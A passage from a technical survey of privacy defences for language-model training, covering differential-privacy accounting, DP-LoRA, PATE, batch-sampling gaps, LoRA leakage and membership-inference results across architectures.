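Sampling greatly reduces the privacy loss from each step, because a record is usually absent from the batch. Suppose the noise gives ε = 1 for records in the batch, and each record enters with probability 0.01. Relative to the whole dataset, the step's ε is then only $\ln(1 + 0.01(e - 1)) \approx 0.017$. Adding up the losses from 10,000 such steps would still give a total ε of 170, which is worthless as a privacy guarantee.

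Simple addition is far too pessimistic, however. The privacy loss of an outcome is the logarithm of how much likelier that outcome is with the record than without it. This loss varies from step to step and is often negative, so the losses partly cancel. Abadi and colleagues' moments accountant tracks the loss through its exponential moments. If $\alpha(\lambda)$ is the logarithm of the average of $e^{\lambda \times \text{loss}}$, the values of $\alpha(\lambda)$ add up over the steps, and the total gives

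$$\delta = \min_{\lambda}\, \exp\big(\alpha(\lambda) - \lambda\varepsilon\big).$$

The payoff is that ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Over a range of settings, a noise multiplier of

$$\sigma = c\,\frac{q\sqrt{T\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

is enough, where $c$ is a constant. With $q$ = 0.01, σ = 4, 10,000 steps (100 epochs) and δ = $10^{-5}$, the moments accountant gives an ε of about 1.26. The best earlier theorem gave 9.34 for the same training run. Newer accountants compute the whole distribution of the loss numerically and often lower ε again without any change to the training.

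The result can also be expressed as the Gaussian curve described earlier. When there are many steps and the sampling rate is small, μ is approximately $q\sqrt{T(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1)}$, which is 0.25 in this example. An attack with a 1% FPR then has a TPR of at most about 1.9%.

ε is normally computed for an attacker who sees the noisy update from every training step. Someone who downloads only the finished weights has less information, so ε may overstate what they can learn. However, developers often train several times with different settings and keep the best model. Choosing among runs on the same private data causes further privacy loss, which an ε computed for the last run alone omits.

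### Why language models make it expensive

Ordinary training uses only the total gradient of a batch, which hardware can compute without forming a separate gradient for each record. Clipping, however, depends on the length of each record's gradient. In a model with a billion weights stored at two bytes each, one gradient takes up 2 gigabytes, so holding 1,000 of them would take 2 terabytes. Abadi and colleagues save memory by processing a few records at a time and adding the noise after the whole batch is done. Large batches then fit in memory but still take a lot of computation.

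The noise also grows with the model. Each weight receives its own random draw, so the noise vector for $d$ weights has a length of about $\sigma C\sqrt{d}$. If σ and $C$ are both 1, the noise vector for a billion weights has a length of about 32,000, while the clipped gradients of 1,000 records add up to a length of at most 1,000. This comparison overstates the problem, because the noise points in a new direction at every step and largely cancels, while the useful part of the gradient persists. The imbalance is still why developers want very large batches or fewer trainable weights.

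McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how these pressures change the best way to allocate a computing budget in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained BERT models, which learn to fill in masked words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and 18 levels of noise. They then used privacy accounting software to find which combinations of dataset, batch size and ε would produce each noise level.

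With a budget of $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, the best private model had about 100 million parameters, compared with 10 billion without privacy. For an ε between 1 and 10, the best configurations typically used 1,000 to 100,000 training tokens per parameter, whereas about 20 is usually recommended for ordinary training. Beyond a certain point, extra computation helped little. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, that point was $10^{20}$ operations and a model of 114 million parameters.

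Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to parameters behaved more as it did at ε = 1 than as it does without noise. McKenna and colleagues ran their experiments with batches of 1,024 and inferred the effect of larger ones, so the figures for the largest budgets are extrapolations. They studied only pretraining, not fine-tuning.

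More data lowers the price. Substituting $q = B/N$ into the formula for σ and dividing by the batch size gives the noise in the average gradient, in units of $C$:

$$\frac{\sigma}{B} = c\,\frac{\sqrt{T\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon N}.$$

The batch size cancels out, and doubling the number of records halves the noise at the same ε. With the same noise, a hospital group with ten million notes can therefore get a much stricter privacy guarantee than a clinic with ten thousand.

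This works only while the batches are large enough. With small batches, the formula would give a tiny σ, and sampling would then no longer provide much protection. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) establishes a limit for training that shuffles the data into $M$ batches per epoch. In *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, van Dijk and Ertan (2026) restate this limit as a minimum σ of $1/\sqrt{2\ln M}$, below which no meaningful guarantee is possible. For 10,000 batches, the minimum is 0.23. A developer with more data therefore has to enlarge the batches too, and pay for the computing. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and $10^{23}$ operations.

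Training a language model with differential privacy works badly when it starts from random weights on a small private dataset. *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* (2024) cites a case in which GPT-2's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human-written text, fell from 65.7 to 15.5 at ε = 3. According to the same paper, differentially private fine-tuning of a publicly pretrained model is almost as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning. Most developers who use DP-SGD on language models therefore only fine-tune with it, although Google has also pretrained a model with it (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025).

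### DP-LoRA

LoRA reduces the number of weights that fine-tuning changes. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $UV$, where $U$ is tall and narrow and $V$ is short and wide. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With an inner dimension of 8, $U$ and $V$ together contain 65,536 weights, 1/256 as many. DP-LoRA trains only these small matrices, using DP-SGD.

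DP-LoRA trains fewer weights than full fine-tuning, so each per-record gradient has proportionally fewer entries. Marek and colleagues train about a million weights when they apply LoRA to the billion-parameter Pythia model, so the norm of the noise vector is about 32 times smaller than in full fine-tuning with the same σ and $C$. The formal privacy guarantee doesn't depend on the number of weights, so full fine-tuning and DP-LoRA have the same ε if they use the same noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps. DP-LoRA may produce a better model for that ε, but experiments are needed to show whether it also runs faster or leaks less in practice.

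The method assumes that the frozen weights contain nothing private, since they receive no noise. Amit, Goldsteen and Farkash (2024), in *SoK*, state explicitly that the frozen layers must have been trained only on public data. If a hospital first fine-tunes all the weights on its notes in the ordinary way and then applies DP-LoRA to the same notes, the privacy guarantee covers only the second stage.

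### Noisy votes instead of noisy gradients

Private aggregation of teacher ensembles (PATE) adds noise to votes instead of gradients. In the original method, from *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016), the developer splits the private records into separate sets and trains a "teacher" model on each. The teachers then vote on a label for each public example. The developer adds noise to the vote counts, picks the label with the highest noisy count and trains a "student" model on the labelled examples. The developer can release the student but has to keep the teachers secret.

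A private record affects only one teacher, so it can move at most one vote from one label to another. With noise of scale $1/\gamma$ votes, each labelled example costs an ε of at most $2\gamma$, and $T$ examples together cost

$$\varepsilon = 4T\gamma^2 + 2\gamma\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

If the noise has a scale of 20 votes, labelling 100 examples gives an ε of about 5.8 at δ = $10^{-5}$. That noise would almost never change the result of a 200-to-50 vote among the teachers, but it would often change the result of a near tie. PATE therefore works best when many independent teachers agree, which requires a lot of private data.

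A developer can also skip the student and use the teachers to answer questions directly, adding noise to each answer, which is called private prediction. Every answer uses up some of the privacy budget, so the service eventually has to stop or let ε rise. Generating text uses the budget especially quickly because each token may need its own noisy vote. For language models, private prompting adapts the idea by giving copies of one model different private examples in their prompts. Marek and colleagues note that such methods need only API access, whereas DP-SGD needs the model's gradients. Amit and colleagues point out that adding noise to the outputs does not protect the private data from an attacker who has the weights.

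### Setting protection layer by layer

DP-SGD normally adds the same amount of noise to every layer, even if some layers reveal more about membership than others. In *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to focus protection on the layers where attacks succeed. They consider services that give customers a model's intermediate representations, the numbers that its inner layers compute from an input.

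One method starts by training a stand-in model on public data and attacking each of its layers to find the more vulnerable ones. During private training, it scales down the gradients of those layers and scales up the others, while keeping each record's total gradient length at or below $C$. The same noise then hides more of the signal in the vulnerable layers. The choice of layers is heuristic, but it need not affect the formal guarantee, because the proof for DP-SGD requires a limit only on the total length of each record's contribution.

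Meng and colleagues tested this on four image datasets but not on a language model. Attack accuracy on the most exposed layer was 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points lower than with ordinary DP-SGD. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 69.8% to 67.9% at ε = 8. Attack accuracy on the first layer rose from 57.0% to 59.0%, so the method moved some of the exposure to another layer.

The proof that ε stays the same has a gap. It bounds only a record's own contribution, but the method calculates the layer weights at each step from the private batch, so one record can also change how the method scales all the others.

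For example, suppose two equally vulnerable layers have one parameter each, $C = 1$, and all 100 records in a batch have the gradient (0.6, 0.8). The method's sum is (60, 80). Adding one record with the gradient (1000, 0) changes the layer weights from 0.6 and 0.8 to about 0.997 and 0.075, because the record's unclipped length dominates them. The sum becomes roughly (101, 7.5). That one record has moved the sum by about 83, but the noise was only meant to hide a movement of 1, so the published ε doesn't follow from the proof. Calculating the layer weights from public data, or from the noisy updates of earlier steps, would fix this.

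*Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns, while fine-tuning a language model, how tightly to clip individual parameters and how much noise to add. Anything such a system learns from private gradients must itself have noise added or be included in the privacy accounting.

### Records, people and copies

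DP-SGD protects whatever the developer treats as one record, known as the privacy unit. Even when the stated ε is correct, this unit may be smaller than a user expects. In language model training, it may be a sequence of a few hundred tokens. A patient with a long file may then have dozens of records, and ε applies to each sequence separately, not to the patient.

*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) compares two ways of protecting all of a person's data. One limits how many records each user contributes and adds enough noise to protect that many records together. The other, user-wise DP-SGD, samples users instead of records, combines several gradients from each user and clips the result, so that $C$ limits each person's influence on a training step. In both cases the number of people matters more than the amount of text. McKenna and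 colleagues warn that the data budget in their scaling laws must count individuals. For example, a million messages from 10,000 employees have an $N$ of 10,000 under a user-level guarantee. By the formula above, the average gradient then carries 100 times as much noise as it would if $N$ were a million.

Copies cause a similar problem. Suppose that the infusion note occurs in five records, because colleagues pasted it into their own notes, and that training has ε = 2 and δ = $10^{-5}$. Adding the copies one at a time and applying the definition at each addition gives the group privacy bound:

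$$\text{TPR} \le e^{5\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta\,(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + e^{2\varepsilon} + e^{3\varepsilon} + e^{4\varepsilon}).$$

The effective ε is 10, so the factor e^ε rises from 7.4 to about 22,000, and δ rises from 0.00001 to 0.034. At a 1% FPR, the two (ε, δ) formulas allow a TPR above 99.99%. The Gaussian curve gives a more useful bound. Its μ rises from 0.5 to 2.5, which raises the highest possible TPR from 3.4% to 57% at a 1% FPR, and from 0.48% to 28% at a 0.1% FPR.

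Models also memorise repeated texts most readily. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models trained on the original data produced ten times as many memorised tokens as models trained on deduplicated data. Removing duplicates before private training therefore helps, but it may miss paraphrases. A user-level guarantee doesn't solve the problem either if the copies belong to different users.

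### Public pretraining and private prompts

Fine-tuning with DP-SGD does not protect the pretraining data. Developers usually justify this by calling that data public. *Position* (2022) objects that text on the open web may still be sensitive. Someone may have posted another person's medical history, for example, or deleted a page after a crawler copied it. The paper also objects that calling the resulting model private conflicts with what people ordinarily mean by the word.

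A developer could argue that anyone could already read those pages, which is a fair defence for an encyclopaedia but a weak one for a leaked document, and a web crawl contains both. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) recommends fine-tuning with differential privacy and also calls for more carefully curated public data for pretraining.

*Position* also argues that benchmarks may exaggerate the benefit of public pretraining, because their "private" texts often resemble the public ones, while a hospital's notes or a company's internal messages may not. It adds that public pretraining works best with models too large to run on a phone or laptop, so users have to send their questions to someone else's server. Better protection for the fine-tuning records can therefore mean less privacy for the people who use the model. Audits have also tested whether similarity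 between the pretraining and fine-tuning data affects how much an attack can detect.

Prompts need separate protection because a training guarantee covers only the data used in training. If a doctor pastes a patient's letter into a chatbot, the provider can read the letter, and the model can repeat it later in the conversation. If the provider keeps the letter and later trains on it, the guarantee for that training run applies to it. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses local differential privacy, in which the user randomises the text before sending it.

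### Accounting for one kind of sampling and running another

The usual accounting assumes that each record enters every batch independently, which is called Poisson sampling. Most training software instead shuffles the dataset once per epoch and cuts it into batches of equal size, because picking records at random from a dataset too large for memory is slow and hardware runs best on batches of a fixed size. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that they shuffled in practice but assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis".

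Shuffling can give a much larger ε than Poisson sampling. In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) compared the two for one epoch of 10,000 steps with σ = 0.5 and δ = $10^{-6}$. Poisson sampling gives an ε below 1.96, while shuffling gives one above 10.99. Going through the data in a fixed order gives about 11.00, so in the worst case shuffling adds almost no protection. With σ = 1.3, ε is small for both methods, but it is still much larger with shuffling (above 0.26) than with Poisson sampling (below 0.031).

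This is partly because a shuffled record always appears once per epoch, whereas Poisson sampling may leave it out. Fixed batch sizes can add to the leak, because the other batches may help reveal which one contained the record. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, also found substantial gaps over several epochs, and showed how to run true Poisson sampling on large datasets with parallel computing.

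These are worst-case calculations, but experiments have also detected the leak. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) attacked image classifiers trained with shuffled DP-SGD and measured a privacy loss of up to four times the claimed ε. They mostly needed small batches and strong attackers to see a gap. For one model with a claimed ε of 1, they measured at least 3.46 with batches of 100, but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000, which is consistent with the claim. For a variant that forms the batches first and then shuffles only their order, they measured an ε of at least 1.00, against a claimed 0.1.

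Researchers have recently looked for a batching scheme that suits the hardware better and still has a sound privacy proof. Random allocation assigns each record to exactly one randomly chosen batch per epoch, independently of the other records, so only the batch sizes vary. Van Dijk and Ertan derive a formula for its trade-off curve. For one epoch with σ = 1, the formula guarantees that no attack's TPR exceeds its FPR by more than one percentage point if there are about 1.14 million batches and 11.4 million records. The formula is very conservative. Its leading term, which closely matched their exact calculations, implies that about 2,700 batches would be enough.

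*Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) also covers random allocation by user, which uses each user's data in a fixed number of randomly chosen steps. It reports a better balance of privacy and quality than Poisson sampling in the applications it considers. However, random allocation is not more private in every respect. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* identifies the parts of the privacy guarantee for which it does at least as well as Poisson sampling.

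*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that many large-scale implementations still use ordinary shuffling for efficiency. An ε computed for Poisson sampling does not apply to such a run, even if the noise, the clipping and the rest of the code are correct.

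## Changing the architecture

An architectural change modifies a model's structure or limits which parts training can update. Developers usually make such changes to save memory and computing, but the changes might also protect the training data. A model with fewer trainable weights may have less room to store individual texts. A model that isn't a transformer, the design behind most language models, may not store texts in a form that known attacks detect. Ensembles such as SELENA instead answer each query with sub-models that weren't trained on the queried text. None of these approaches comes with a proof that covers all attacks.

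### Fewer trainable weights

The rank of a LoRA adapter is the inner dimension of its two small matrices. Doubling the rank doubles the number of trainable weights and widens the range of changes the adapter can make to the weight matrix it adapts.

In 2024 Amit and colleagues compared LoRA with other ways of shrinking a model. In one test, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights, to recognise hateful tweets. They took the role of an auditor who holds the training data, so they could train each attack on 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members before testing it on others. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions.

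| Version of RoBERTa | Weights trained or kept | Attack AUC | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 125 million | 0.798 | 79.1% |
| Distilled model | 83 million | 0.736 | 78.2% |
| Pruning after training | 85 million | 0.671 | 69.3% |
| GAP pruning | 73 million | 0.580 | 74.5% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 1.5 million | 0.582 | 79.8% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 2 | 125 million | 0.543 | 72.4% |
| DP-LoRA, ε = 2 | 1.5 million | 0.536 | 74.0% |

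LoRA removed nearly three quarters of the attack's advantage over guessing without reducing accuracy. DP-LoRA lowered the AUC by another 0.046, but accuracy fell by almost six percentage points. Amit and colleagues concluded that the two differentially private methods protected best in most cases, and that LoRA alone was a good compromise for developers who find those methods impractical.

Pruning deletes weights that seem unimportant, in this case those closest to zero. Pruning after training was a poor defence, because the attack's AUC against RoBERTa fell below 0.6 only when accuracy had dropped by more than 20%. GAP pruning did better, but it prunes during training and also penalises the difference between the model's highest and lowest outputs. That penalty flattens the confidence scores the attacks use, so the result is weak evidence about pruning itself.

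Smaller models gave mixed results. The distilled RoBERTa, which has half as many layers, leaked less than the full model on tweets but more on film reviews (an AUC of 0.673 against 0.630). Using a small version of Flan-T5 lowered the AUC from 0.576 to 0.543 and accuracy from 75.9% to 70.0%. Prompt tuning, which trains only a few artificial tokens placed in the input, used 30,000 weights on Flan-T5, compared with 880,000 for LoRA. Its AUC was 0.551 against LoRA's 0.563, a difference smaller than the variation between repetitions, and its accuracy was eight percentage points lower.

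Leakage depends on the number of updates as well as the number of weights. When Amit and colleagues raised the batch size from 16 to 256 over ten epochs, adjusting the learning rate to keep test accuracy about the same, the model received fewer updates and the attacks became less successful.

These attacks were weak by later standards, identifying at most 2.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate even against undefended models. The models only assigned a label to each text, whereas a model that generates text gives an attacker a probability for every token. The attacks also did not compare the fine-tuned model with the pretrained one, a comparison that later changed the conclusions.

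### When the attacker has the base model

Zhang and colleagues, who designed the paraphrasing defence SOFT, also found that generative models leaked less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. In their 2025 tests, the average AUC was 0.641 for LoRA and 0.819 for full fine-tuning. But LoRA models leaked much more than their average under the reference-based attacks.

A LoRA adapter makes such attacks easy because it works only with the base model it was trained on, which its documentation usually names. An attacker who can run a published adapter therefore already has a reference model.

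*LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this helps. It responded to earlier work that had tried only one attack and found LoRA models invulnerable to membership inference. Ran and colleagues tried fifteen attacks on three language models, each fine-tuned with rank-4 LoRA on news articles, chatbot conversations and medical exam questions. They drew members and non-members at random from the same collections, which avoids the date differences that inflated some earlier results.

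For Llama-2, a model with 7 billion weights, an attack using only the loss had AUCs of 0.648 on the news, 0.530 on the chatbot conversations and 0.600 on the medical questions. The best attack without a reference model reached 0.735, 0.687 and 0.689, and using the pretrained model as a reference raised the AUCs to 0.765, 0.721 and 0.775. A developer who had tested only the loss would have thought the conversations almost safe, because random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

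The adapter had about 10 million weights, or 1,000 for each of the 10,000 news articles, so it had ample room to store details of individual articles. After ten epochs of training instead of three, the best attacks on Llama-2 came close to an AUC of 1. Few developers would train that long, because the model was by then getting worse on new text, but the result shows that using a small adapter doesn't guarantee low leakage.

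Ran and colleagues then tried several changes to the fine-tuning of Llama-2. The table shows the best AUC that any of their attacks achieved.

| Fine-tuning method | News | Conversations | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA as above | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 |
| Weight decay of 0.1 | 0.766 | 0.721 | 0.777 |
| 4-bit base model (qLoRA) | 0.735 | 0.695 | 0.751 |
| No adapters on "up" and "gate" matrices | 0.620 | 0.628 | 0.654 |
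| Dropout of 95% | 0.610 | 0.611 | 0.691 |
| DP-LoRA, ε = 10 | 0.539 | 0.525 | 0.527 |

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made no difference. Dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step, helped considerably at the extreme rate of 95%. It barely changed the loss on new text, raising perplexity on the medical questions by about 1%.

The placement of the adapters also mattered. In each layer of Llama-2, a feed-forward block expands the representation of each token with an "up" and a "gate" matrix, then compresses it with a "down" matrix. Ran and colleagues adjusted the rank so that every arrangement had roughly the same number of trainable weights. On the news data, adapters on all the matrices gave an AUC of 0.765. Using adapters on the "down" matrices alone lowered the AUC to 0.585 and raised perplexity by about 1%. Leaving out the "up" and "gate"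 matrices hurt performance more on the medical questions, possibly because those matrices help the model learn medical facts.

So the same number of trainable weights can produce very different amounts of leakage. With the adapter size held roughly constant, the AUC rose with the size of the frozen base model up to about a billion weights and then fell. The capacity hypothesis is at best incomplete, since leakage varied even though none of these comparisons changed the adapter's capacity.

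DP-LoRA brought every attack close to guessing, but at ε = 10 perplexity on new text rose by 13% for the news, 4% for the conversations and 15% for the medical questions. Training took 31, 7 and 11 times as long respectively. Ran and colleagues consider this impractical and prefer dropout or leaving out the vulnerable matrices. That preference is reasonable if an AUC of 0.6 to 0.7 is acceptable and nobody finds a better attack. The slowdown varied more than fourfold between datasets on the same model, so differential privacy does not slow training by a fixed factor, and better software might reduce the slowdown.

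### Separating the adapter from the noise

DP-LoRA combines a small set of trainable weights with clipping and noise. To find out how much each contributes, researchers need to vary the rank without noise and then add noise at a fixed rank. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) does both on LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion weights. Such a model learns to fill in masked tokens from the text on both sides, instead of predicting each token from the ones before it.

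The attack first finds the 64 tokens of a text that the pretrained model predicts with the least confidence. It then masks them all at once and compares the probabilities that the fine-tuned and pretrained models give to the correct tokens. The score is the fine-tuned model's average gain in log-probability, with each token's gain or loss capped at a factor of 1.5 so that a few extreme tokens can't dominate. A second version doesn't use the pretrained model.

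Jun and No fine-tuned LLaDA for four epochs on 1,000 texts from arXiv, a repository of scientific papers, and used 1,000 others as non-members. The perplexities are for those non-members.

| Training method | Share of weights trained | Perplexity | AUC with pretrained model | AUC without it | TPR at 1% FPR, with pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 4.74 | 0.938 | 0.617 | 53.9% |
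| LoRA, rank 1,024 | 6.28% | 4.66 | 0.675 | 0.544 | 6.6% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 1.65% | 4.71 | 0.588 | 0.512 | 2.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.42% | 4.89 | 0.545 | 0.503 | 1.8% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.10% | 5.22 | 0.512 | 0.498 | 0.7% |
| DP-LoRA, rank 1,024, ε = 20 | 6.28% | 7.05 | 0.520 | 0.498 | 1.4% |
| DP-LoRA, rank 1,024, ε = 10 | 6.28% | 7.89 | 0.514 | 0.498 | 1.3% |
| DP-LoRA, rank 1,024, ε = 1 | 6.28% | 18.67 | 0.502 | 0.498 | 1.2% |
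| DP-LoRA, rank 1,024, ε = 0.01 | 6.28% | 55.77 | 0.529 | 0.497 | 1.3% |

Switching from full fine-tuning to rank-1,024 LoRA lowered the AUC from 0.938 to 0.675 and slightly improved perplexity. Adding differentially private clipping and noise (ε = 10) lowered the AUC further, to 0.514, but raised perplexity from 4.66 to 7.89. In this experiment, LoRA therefore accounted for most of the reduction in AUC without any loss of quality.

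These results fit the capacity hypothesis. The AUC rises steadily with the rank, and rank 256 gives better perplexity and far less leakage than full fine-tuning. Stopping full fine-tuning earlier would probably not have closed the gap. Jun and No found that, averaged over six kinds of text, two epochs of full fine-tuning achieved only about a quarter of the eventual improvement in loss on new text, but the AUC was already 0.73.

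The result for rank 16 is less impressive than it looks, because that adapter may have learned hardly anything from its members, leaving little for an attack to detect. Full fine-tuning lowered the loss on non-members by about 0.10 on average across the six kinds of text, which is equivalent to lowering perplexity by about 10%. LLaDA's perplexity before fine-tuning was about 5.24 if the arXiv texts were typical, and the rank-16 adapter reached 5.22.

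By the same estimate, all four DP-LoRA models were worse than LLaDA without any fine-tuning, so a developer would have no reason to release them. But the experiment was a hard case for differential privacy, because it had only 1,000 records and, at rank 1,024, the noise affected about 500 million weights. Holding the rank fixed isolates the effect of the noise, but a developer who wanted a private model would choose a lower rank and collect more data. In LoRA-Leak, which used 8,000 to 10,000 texts and much smaller default adapters, the damage at ε = 10 was far milder.

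The measured AUC of 0.529 at ε = 0.01 is above 0.505, the maximum that this ε allows for random members and non-members. With 1,000 texts in each group, chance alone can shift a measured AUC by about 0.025 in either direction, which could explain the excess of 0.024. For the same reason, the small differences among the four DP-LoRA models are weak evidence that the models really differ. Jun and No also warn that their accounting only approximates how the software sampled its batches, so their values of ε are not a certified guarantee. They ran this comparison on one kind of text with one random seed.

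Amit and colleagues found that attacks on RoBERTa and Flan-T5 worked almost equally well against DP-LoRA and full fine-tuning with DP-SGD when both had ε = 2, with AUCs differing by less than 0.01. DP-LoRA was up to 1.6 percentage points more accurate than full fine-tuning on RoBERTa, but two points less accurate on Flan-T5. Audits would be needed to determine whether the two methods leak equally on data unlike the pretraining text.

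### Fixed input subspaces

*FISGuard* (Jiang and Shen, August 2026) restricts which directions of a text's representation the trainable weights can respond to. The defence is designed for federated learning, where several organisations, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client computes updates on its own records and sends them to a central server. The attacker is that server, which sees the clients' gradients and can attack before training has finished.

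A linear layer multiplies an input representation $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. For a batch of records with representations $x_i$ and error signals $\delta_i$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = \sum_i \delta_i x_i^{\top}.$$

Every row of this gradient is a weighted sum of the private representations. In an attack called ProjRes, the server therefore computes the representation of a candidate text and measures how much of it lies outside the span of the rows. This residual should be zero or close to zero for a member.

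Suppose representations have three coordinates, and a client's batch contains records at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Each row of the gradient then has the form $(a, b, 0)$. The first record has this form, but a non-member at (1, 1, 2) leaves a residual of 2 in the third coordinate, so the server can tell them apart.

FISGuard writes the change to the weights as

$$\Delta W = UQ,$$

which is the form of a LoRA adapter with one of its two matrices frozen. Before training, the server runs public texts through the pretrained model and collects their representations. It uses a singular value decomposition to find the $r$ directions that account for most of their variation, and these become the rows of $Q$. The clients train only $U$, whose gradient is

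$$\nabla_U \mathcal{L} = \sum_i \delta_i (Qx_i)^{\top}.$$

If $Q$ keeps the first two coordinates in the example, the batch becomes (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the non-member becomes (1, 1). The two private records span the whole plane, so every candidate lies in their span and the residual is zero for members and non-members alike.

The protection depends on the batch covering all $r$ directions. If the client had only the first record, the rows would have the form $(a, 0)$, and the non-member would again leave a residual. A small $r$ makes full coverage easier but discards more of the information in the text. Jiang and Shen use public data to choose the directions because a random projection would probably discard more of the useful information.

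The tests of FISGuard covered BERT and GPT-2 Large, three text classification tasks and two kinds of adapter. In most of the 12 combinations, the AUC of ProjRes fell to about 0.5, while accuracy stayed close to that of the undefended model. Each test used only 100 members and 100 non-members, so a measured AUC of 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.08. That is also too few non-members to measure the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

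The construction removes the quantity ProjRes measures, but the gradient of $U$ still depends on the private records. A server that knows the defence could compute the gradient a candidate text would produce and look for traces of it in the client's update. It could also wait for the finished model and compare losses. The argument for FISGuard doesn't rule out either attack, and the reported AUCs are for ProjRes.

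### Replacing attention

A more radical change is to replace the transformer. Transformers use attention, which relates each token directly to the tokens before it. Mamba instead keeps an internal state that it updates with each token. RWKV-4 also processes text recurrently, using a linear form of attention. RecurrentGemma combines recurrence with attention to nearby tokens only. If attacks depended on something specific to ordinary attention, they should do worse on these models.

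In April 2026, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues tested this in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* with an attack that learns to recognise members from examples. Anyone who fine-tunes a public model knows exactly which texts are members, so training data for such an attack is easy to make. They fine-tuned ten transformers on three collections of text. For every token, they computed 154 numbers from the fine-tuned model and its pretrained version, including each model's loss, the rank of the correct token and the scores of the most and least likely tokens. They then trained a classifier with fewer than 500,000 weights to identify members from the sequence of these numbers.

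Training on a wider variety of models and datasets helped the classifier generalise. A classifier trained on 18,000 texts and a single fine-tuned model had an AUC of 0.998 on other texts from the same source but only 0.796 on new models and datasets. With the same number of texts spread over 30 combinations of model and dataset, the AUC on new combinations was 0.860. The final attack used all 540,000 texts.

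Ilić and colleagues applied it without retraining to seven other transformers and the three alternatives, on four datasets that were also new to it.

| Target model | AUC of plain loss | AUC of learned attack | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven transformers (average) | 0.622 | 0.908 | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| Mamba, 2.8 billion weights | 0.867 | 0.963 | 56.9% | 24.0% |
| RWKV-4, 3 billion weights | 0.786 | 0.972 | 59.3% | 29.2% |
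| RecurrentGemma, 2 billion weights | 0.860 | 0.936 | 39.9% | 16.6% |

The attack was trained only on transformers, yet its AUC was higher on all three alternative architectures. Ilić and colleagues infer that the signal comes from the training objective. Cross-entropy training minimises the next-token loss, so it makes the training texts more probable than they were under the pretrained model, whatever the architecture. Consistent with this, the features that compared the fine-tuned and pretrained models mattered most for every architecture. Shuffling them lowered the AUC by 0.27 to 0.42, more than shuffling the features taken from either model alone.

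The experiment shows that a model can leak membership without ordinary attention. It doesn't establish that the training objective causes the leakage, because all the models had the same objective. They also had the same fine-tuning datasets, learning rate and number of epochs. A direct test would change the objective and keep the architecture the same.

The higher AUCs also do not show that the alternatives are inherently less private. The comparison used one model of each kind, each with its own pretraining data. The plain loss also separated members from non-members much better on the alternatives than on the transformers, which suggests that the shared fine-tuning settings made the alternatives overfit more. Tuning the settings for each architecture might narrow the difference or reverse it.

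One possible explanation is that the three alternatives were fully fine-tuned, while some of the transformers were fine-tuned with LoRA. Ilić and colleagues checked this by looking only at the three fully fine-tuned transformers with 2 to 7 billion parameters. These transformers had an average AUC of 0.914, still below the alternatives' average of 0.957.

In the same results, models fine-tuned with LoRA were almost as vulnerable as fully fine-tuned ones. Mistral-7B, Phi-2 and OPT-2.7B had rank-16 adapters, and their published scores average to an AUC of 0.899, compared with 0.914 for full fine-tuning. When the fine-tuning data were BBC news articles and their summaries, the attack identified 84.8% of the members in Mistral-7B's data at a 1% FPR. The LoRA and fully fine-tuned models have different base models, so this comparison is less clean than the one on LLaDA, but it still shows that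 a low rank can't be treated as a defence in itself.

The amount of training may explain much of the conflict with the AUC of 0.512 that Jun and No measured at the same rank. Their adapter received about 80 updates on 1,000 texts. Ilić and colleagues attacked adapters that had received roughly 1,700 or more updates on about ten times as many texts. The attacks and the models also differed, so nobody yet knows how large LoRA's benefit is when both methods have trained long enough to reach the same quality.

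The learned attack needs a pretrained checkpoint with the same architecture as the target, and the target's scores for the whole vocabulary at every position, which commercial services don't normally provide. Ilić and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuning data. The attack is also weaker when the text was already in the pretraining data. On Wikipedia articles, which probably were, its AUC was 0.781 for Llama-2 and 0.796 for the larger of two Pythia models.

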